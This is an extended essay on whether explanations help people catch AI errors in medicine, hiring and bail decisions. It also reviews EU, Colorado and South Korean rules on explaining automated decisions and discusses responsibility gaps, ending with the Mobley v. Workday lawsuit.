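In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers deliberately biased. One such model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

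Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the advice moved them from that figure.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two percentage points of the diagnostic accuracy lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. An explanation can expose a model's fault without preventing a misdiagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose map highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, because the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Some clinicians who saw the map still diagnosed pneumonia.

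In another study, heat maps added little to AI predictions. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, the predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the most reliable of those it reviewed.

Experience only partly protects people against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.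 The team had simulated the product, so these figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

### Better averages without better checking

Explanations can raise average accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake. Suppose advice is right in a share *a* of cases, people follow right advice with probability *h*, and they correct wrong advice with probability *c*. Their accuracy is

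$$a\,h + (1-a)\,c$$

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both probabilities. Adding a written explanation raised *h* from 69.9% to 74.6%, while *c* fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. At these rates, accuracy would rise from about 64% to 67% if the advice were right 80% of the time, and it would rise whenever the advice was right more than about a third of the time. The gain comes from people agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. The researchers warn against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

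Some favourable studies are hard to interpret. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so anything that made people trust the advice more would have improved accuracy too.

### Recruiters who copy the system's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased hiring advice. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to favour one racial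 group over the other.

Without AI advice, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They then saw recommendations with different amounts of racial bias, including a moderate amount copied from real language models. When moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When the advice always favoured White candidates, participants did so 90% of the time. They followed advice favouring non-White candidates about as closely. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates after seeing advice that always favoured non-White candidates.

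The experiment shows that a human check may do almost nothing to remove bias from a shortlist. It is weaker evidence that recruiters would reject a clearly better candidate on a system's advice, because the candidates were so closely matched that the employer lost nothing in quality when recruiters followed it. Participants also saw no explanations. Those who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

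### A judge with a readable score

The best test in a real courtroom used the Public Safety Assessment, whose scoring rules are public. Dane County, Wisconsin, combined the score with local policy to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official deciding on release received the score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first known real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

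Measuring the official's mistakes is difficult, because nobody can see how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation provides a way round this. If *q* is the share of all arrested people who would stay out of trouble if released without payment, the error rate is

$$P(\text{released, offends}) + \big[q - P(\text{released, does not offend})\big]$$

where "released" means released without payment. The bracket is the share of people who had to pay bail unnecessarily. Nobody knows *q*, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

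Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to interim data on 1,891 cases and found that showing the official the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate. The official's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 24% after seeing it. Following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the official, because it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often, especially on non-White people.

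Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Officials released 45% of people with the second-highest score for new crime without payment when they saw the score, and 58% when they did not. But the share of people who committed new crimes hardly changed, at 28% in the first half of the trial and 27% in the second. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

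The researchers' best guess is that the score distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If so, even perfect use of the score could have achieved little. The trial shows that officials can have a score they understand and still make no better decisions. It compared a readable score with no score, so it can't show whether a black box would have done worse.

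Judges may also stop paying attention to risk scores. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers studied a Texas county that introduced the scores abruptly (*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, 2025). Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

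Wisconsin's dropout-risk labels had a similarly uncertain effect. School staff received the labels with little explanation, so the result doesn't show whether a better explanation would have led them to help pupils more.

### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

In arguing for interpretable models, Rudin assumes that people who can see how a model works will be better at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested this in experiments with several thousand participants, who used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Only some of them could see how the model worked. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, those participants were less likely than the others to correct it.

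The researchers suspected information overload, since people busy with the formula might not notice that the apartment was odd. A later look at their first two experiments fits this explanation. People who saw a clear model with eight features did worst, both at working out what the model would predict and at predicting prices themselves. This weakens the case for readable models, but only somewhat, because an auditor with a week to examine a model is in a different position from someone making a quick estimate. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule were also examining the model itself rather than deciding about a patient.

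*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields. It measured differences in performance as *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

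How good people were at the task without help mattered more. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice. The teacher in Lowell who caught the essay-scoring fault fits this pattern, since a teacher can mark an essay without software.

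A 2026 update is more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Studies that provided explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. But those studies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Explanations could also produce such a gain simply by persuading people to follow advice that is usually right. Combinations of people and AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35).

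### Why people follow bad advice

People may take an explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the system is competent. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links a language model's visible reasoning to people's belief that the model understands the problem and knows better than they do. It also cites experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

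Physicians, too, can be misled by a model's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

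The model was right far more often when a source seemed to support its answer, so apparent support was a useful sign. But it also made the model's errors more persuasive. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference.

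Time pressure and reassuring explanations can also encourage over-reliance, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review. Under-reliance is also common. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through patient cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

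### Whether researchers tested the wrong explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but gives a doctor no argument to check. Written reasons might help more, and there is some evidence for this. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw the plain diagnosis.

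The researchers conclude that reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. When its diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without. The advantage of reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. There is clearer evidence that the lists did harm, because radiologists who saw one followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

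Other studies also found benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites one in which some of the advice was wrong, and explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations are more valuable on difficult tasks, perhaps because checking a reason then takes less effort than solving the problem. Counterfactual images did better than LIME in a study of 118 non-experts, but it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and people can trust a system more without getting better at catching its errors.

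Another remedy is to make people think for themselves, either by having them decide before they see the advice or by showing them evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. A related attempt to give doctors more room to think had disappointing results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical-care physicians six difficult cases and assigned each physician to one kind of advice. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment as a panel.

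| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians did clearly better with a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid, though none of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation was often poor, and physicians who always followed it would have chosen well only 31.8% of the time, but many chose a similar, better treatment instead. The researchers think a simple recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case, while several options distracted them from the patient. One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

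Having people decide first doesn't guarantee that they will resist a model's errors either. In Chanda's study, physicians recorded their own answers first but still abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones when a source seemed to support the model's error. Deciding first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

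## What the law requires to be explained

Patients and job applicants can use explanations to contest a decision, even if explanations may do little to improve a doctor's or recruiter's judgement. Several laws now require deployers to give people some explanation of automated decisions. The laws differ in how much deployers must explain and in what happens if nobody knows how the system reached its decision. Most of them do more for job applicants than for patients or defendants.

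### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask for it.

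Companies could at first avoid both articles by splitting the work. An agency that calculated a score could say that its client made the decision, and the client could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, said that the lender had made the decision. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning seems to cover a vendor whose software grades applicants for a recruiter who reads only the applications with the top grades.

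That ruling did not settle what the agency then had to explain. A second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had given the customer neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's court what the agency should do.

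In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A full description of every step is not enough either, according to Data Protection Hub's summary of the case. The first REACH VET model shows why, although EU law doesn't apply to it. A veteran who received the whole method, a formula with 61 weights, would probably still not know what had put them on the list.

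The court suggested that an organisation could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for example, that the customer would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. The court didn't insist on this form, so a ranked list of factors might also be enough. But the word "actually" means that the explanation must by law reflect how the decision was really made, and methods such as LIME and SHAP can rank the factors behind the same decision differently. A counterfactual is safer for the agency because a regulator can check it directly.

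Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information if releasing it would endanger a trade secret. The court held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the judges ruled without learning how COMPAS weighed its factors.

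These rights are narrow. They don't normally apply when a doctor considers a sepsis alert along with an examination, because the decision is not solely automated. A separate directive covers police and criminal prosecutors.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The digital-rights group EDRi warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the rewrite could have made it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. A compromise draft that national governments discussed in March 2026 leaves Article 22 as it is. This makes the change much less likely, but the governments and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text.

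### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

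A university might have to say, for instance, that software ranked an applicant in the bottom fifth, that staff considered the ranking and that low mathematics marks were the main reason for the refusal. The article doesn't clearly require it to say how the software turned those marks into a rank. The GDPR standard goes further, since an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" can hardly leave out the calculation altogether.

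The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. The list includes software for admissions and marking, recruitment and promotion, credit scoring, and decisions about public benefits. It also includes some tools that police use to assess whether someone will reoffend, and tools that help judges research or interpret facts and law.

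Most diagnostic software is not listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. A program that looks for cancer on a mammogram is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before anyone can sell it. Its developer has to meet strict requirements, but the patient gets no right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III does cover systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, so patients could have a right to an explanation of those decisions.

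Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The amended Act also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where developers of some regulated products can skip requirements because product law already gives equal protection (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

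It is less clear when Article 86 itself starts to apply. Article 113 sets the starting dates and postpones part of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read alone, Article 86 has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, it gives rights only over high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. An applicant who invoked Article 86 in early 2027 would probably be told that no hiring software was yet legally high-risk. A court could disagree, but the more natural reading is that nobody can use the right in practice before 2 December 2027. Even after that, systems already on the market may escape the rules until their developers significantly change their design.

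Article 86 also does not apply if another EU law already provides the same right. If software rejects an applicant with no real human involvement, the applicant would rely on the GDPR. Article 86 will matter most to applicants rejected by a recruiter who used the software.

### Colorado's replacement law

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and public bodies owe people due process, which Houston teachers invoked to challenge their school district's use of algorithmic evaluations. Beyond that, much depends on state law.

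In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and assess their systems every year. The state replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) explains that the new law removes those duties and focuses on telling people about decisions. From 1 January 2027, SB 26-189 applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services if software "materially influences" them.

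A deployer must first give notice that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to see the personal data behind the decision, correct errors, and have a human reconsider the case "to the extent commercially reasonable". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists what the reviewer needs, including the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. An employer can supply that information only if its software vendor can provide it.

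The law largely exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law. The list of decisions it covers doesn't mention bail or sentencing. As in Europe, someone who loses a job because of an algorithm's decision is entitled to more explanation than a patient whose illness an algorithm missed.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. Under it, a deployer can't just tell people they failed to meet its internal standards, but giving "credit score and length of employment" as the reasons would be specific enough. If the decision rested on a score, the deployer must disclose the score and the data behind it. If an employer rejected an applicant partly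 because of a socioeconomic status that software guessed from their address and past jobs, the employer must say so.

Under the August draft, a deployer also breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the main reasons why the software influenced the decision, even if nobody knows them. Taken literally, this would stop an employer from using a black box to reject people unless some method could give accurate reasons for each rejection. In practice the standard may be easier to meet, because even a network that nobody can follow could yield two true reasons, such as credit score and length of employment. An applicant given those reasons still wouldn't know how the software combined them, or whether a credit score ten points higher would have helped.

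Under the same draft, deployers don't have to reveal trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they withhold information for that reason. Unlike the EU court's ruling, the draft doesn't require a court or regulator to check each trade secret claim.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Under this version, the state would presume that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about the person and then decided in line with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer might indeed reach the same conclusion independently, and the draft lets the employer prove that this happened. But people in hiring experiments followed biased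 recommendations closely, so agreement is reasonable evidence of influence. Without some presumption, employers in Colorado could also end up deciding for themselves whether the law applies to them, as employers did under New York City's audit law.

Crenshaw also opposed letting people see their final score, since they might use it to work out the model's logic. The October draft would let people see the score but not demand a correction to it, so an applicant could fix a wrong date of employment but not dispute the software's prediction from the correct date. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, told the state's hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility.

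The law may not be enforceable when it takes effect. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the federal government moved to join the case. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. The resulting court order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any replacement law. It bars the state from enforcing the law against anything a company does up to 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law temporarily. Enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If the court has not ruled by January, employers will have legal duties that the state can't yet punish them for ignoring. Applicants can't sue under the law. Once enforcement is possible, penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix the problem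 first.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states in *A view from DC* (2026), California covers only larger or data-heavy businesses, and only software that makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. Covered businesses generally have to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. An employer whose recruiters carefully review every application could fall outside California's rules and still owe rejected applicants an explanation in Colorado.

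### Medical software and courtroom evidence in the US

American patients seldom have a legal right to an explanation of a model's output, but federal law gives developers a reason to explain it to doctors. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't rely mainly on it. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

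The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to build it and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show the doctor the patient information behind each recommendation and flag any important information that is missing. A points score that cites a published medical guideline could qualify, but a network that reads X-rays can't, however well its developer explains it. In the 2022 version, the FDA also said that doctors have too little time in an emergency to review the basis of a warning.

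When doctors can't review the basis of software's advice, the FDA regulates the software as a device and can authorise it on evidence that it is safe and works. A developer can therefore satisfy federal law by making the advice reviewable or by proving the software's performance, which is close to what supporters of testing want. The weak point is that the law relies on doctors to review the basis of a recommendation properly when they can, and Chanda's study of skin conditions gives good reason to doubt that they will.

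Courts can similarly require an explanation or proof of reliability. A US federal judge has to check that an expert's testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, but a lawyer might avoid this check by presenting a program's output without an expert. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary invited comments on a proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The rule would require such output to be based on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

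The rule is not in force. The Supreme Court would first have to adopt it and give Congress time to object. If it takes effect, prosecutors could probably satisfy it with good validation studies, without explaining each step of the program. It would matter for evidence such as a DNA program's result at a federal trial. It would not help defendants like Eric Loomis, because state courts have their own rules of evidence, and even in federal court the rules mostly don't apply to bail or sentencing.

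### South Korea's limit

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI must have measures in place to explain its final results and the main criteria behind them, and to give an overview of the training data. High-impact uses include hiring and lending. They also include medical devices, which Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not cover. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

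Under the Korean rule, a company owes these explanations only as far as they are technically feasible. If nobody can explain a network's output, the applicant may have to go without an explanation, whereas under Colorado's August draft the employer would have to stop relying on the network or break the law. The Korean rule makes fewer impossible demands, but it gives developers little reason to choose a model that people can understand.

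### A notice to a rejected applicant

Suppose that in January 2027 an employer uses a commercial program to screen people for a job and sends one of them this message:

> Thank you for applying to be a warehouse supervisor. We have decided not to interview you. A program called Sorter 4.2, made by Example Software, gave your application 41 points out of 100. We interviewed everyone who scored 60 or more. Nobody here read your application. Your score was low mainly because you have supervised staff for 14 months, not the 36 we asked for, and listed no forklift licence. With 36 months and no other change, you would have scored 63. The program used only your application form. You can use this link to see your data, correct mistakes or ask a trained manager to reconsider.

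It is much more informative than most rejection letters, but it doesn't meet every duty.

| Duty | Does the notice meet it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, information about the logic | Probably, if it is true. It names the data, says how they counted and gives a change that would have reversed the result. |
| GDPR, safeguards for automated decisions | Partly. It offers human review but doesn't invite the applicant to put their own view. |
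| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, though the applicant probably can't use this right until December 2027. |
| Colorado, notice of use | No. The employer had to give this notice separately, before it used the program. |
| Colorado, account within 30 days | Yes, if it arrives in time. It gives the decision, the program's role, the score and specific reasons. |
| Colorado, correction and review | Not quite. The August draft also requires a postal address or a free phone number. |
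| South Korea, explanation of results | Partly. It gives the main criteria but nothing about the training data. |

The employer may also have broken the GDPR before it explained the decision. Because nobody read the application, the decision was solely automated, which the GDPR permits only on three grounds. Without one of them, the decision breaches the GDPR however clearly the employer explains it.

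The notice's accuracy depends on where its reasons came from. If Sorter adds up points, the vendor can read the reasons directly from the points. If Sorter is a neural network and a language model wrote the reasons afterwards, the notice could look the same and be wrong. The sentence about 36 months is the easiest to check, because a regulator could change that one entry, run version 4.2 again and see whether the score is 63. This works only if the vendor has kept that version.

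An applicant who has supervised staff for 40 months, rather than the 14 stated in the notice, can now point out the error and ask for a new decision. An applicant who does have only 14 months, but thinks requiring 36 is absurd for this job, gets less help because none of these duties to explain makes the employer defend its criteria. Discrimination law might, if the requirement excludes far more women than men. The applicant also can't tell from the notice whether the same form would have scored 41 under another name.

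## Who is responsible for a decision nobody can explain?

An applicant who gets a full explanation of a rejection may still not know who must answer for it. The recruiter can blame the software's score, and the vendor can say that the recruiter chose whom to reject. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do, and he called this a *responsibility gap*.

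### The responsibility gap

Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have been able to foresee what would happen and free to act differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes how it behaves. The maker answers for faults in the design, and the user answers for using it wrongly.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.
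4. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be nobody who had enough control to deserve blame.

He thought society was unlikely to give up these machines, so it would have to live with the gap or find new ways to deal with it.

Few of the systems in hospitals and courts keep learning while people use them. The first REACH VET formula, for example, stayed the same until someone refitted it. But the argument doesn't depend on continued learning, because developers can't foresee every output of a network even if it stays fixed after training.

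The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. People still chose the target, the data and whether to use the system, and we often blame people for harm even if they couldn't have foreseen the particular case. A bus company that skips brake inspections doesn't know which bus will crash, but it knows that crashes become more likely. Similarly, the developers of the care-management score could have asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness, even though they couldn't have known which Black patients would miss out on extra nursing.

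This reply works less well for faults that careful people would miss. Suppose a hospital tests a network thoroughly on its own X-rays, but the network later fails because it relied on a shortcut nobody had reason to suspect. The hospital may have done nothing wrong, and Matthias would be right that nobody deserves blame. It could still owe the patient compensation and an honest account, and it would deserve blame if it ignored the next such failure.

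Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are really four gaps:

- A *culpability gap*, which is closest to Matthias's, exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't understand or explain their own part in a decision. A clinician who rings a veteran without knowing what put them on the list is in this position.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, as Eric Loomis couldn't.
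- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. An employer may assume that the vendor has tested for bias, for example, while the vendor leaves it to the employer.

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Compensation would help an injured patient, but it wouldn't help the clinician explain the decision. Publishing the COMPAS formula would help defendants question their scores without settling who was to blame for a bad sentence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want institutions to design the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so that at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

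### Blaming the nearest person

Naming a responsible person can also create a scapegoat. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The valve stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean it had closed. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them.

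A doctor who follows a wrong alert can be blamed for an error that was hard to catch, and so can a recruiter with hundreds of graded applications and one afternoon to read them. Even experienced people often follow bad advice, so an institution that relies on them to catch every error expects more than most can do. But a recruiter who has time to read the low-graded applications and never opens them shares the blame for what happens to those applicants. When people lack the information, time or authority to notice an error and act on it, more of the blame belongs to whoever set up their job that way.

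### How opacity weakens accountability

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) divides accountability, as Bovens defines it, into three stages: information, debate and consequences. Busuioc argues that when public bodies use opaque systems, problems arise at each stage.

The first difficulty is getting information about the software. Public bodies often buy it to save money, and few have staff who can assess it. If the formula is secret, they depend on the vendor to report its faults, but the vendor has a financial reason not to.

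Debating whether a decision was justified also becomes harder, because officials can't defend a calculation they can't follow. Designers make policy choices, such as which kind of fairness a risk score should satisfy. Computer scientists argued about that choice in COMPAS after courts had started using the score. Busuioc thinks the justice system should have debated it beforehand. Even a clear explanation of the software wouldn't show how much its output influenced the official. Busuioc cites research suggesting that people can use automated advice as a "moral buffer" and feel less responsible for what they decide.

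Consequences depend on both earlier stages, because nobody can punish or repair a failure that nobody has diagnosed. The people harmed by bad decisions are usually the ones who report them. If they can't tell that a decision was wrong, they have little basis for a complaint, and the fault remains.

Busuioc concludes that responsibility stays with people. Managers should buy only tools that let their staff give reasons for decisions, and should make sure the tools have been tested independently. Officials who rely on a score must answer for the decision. That last duty could make a caseworker a crumple zone, taking the blame for software that the agency bought and the caseworker usually can't refuse to use. It is fair only if managers have met their own duties first.

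Investigators have found many faults by comparing a model's outputs with outcomes, so people can still be held accountable for a model nobody can explain if someone has the right records. Those records can be hard to get, as a lawsuit against Workday shows.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

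His own record is suggestive but can't prove much. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, and each result was independent of the others, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

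$$(1 - 0.076)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about one in 2,700. But if he applied for competitive jobs and his chance was 3%, it would be about one in 20. To tell bias from bad luck, someone would have to compare many applicants.

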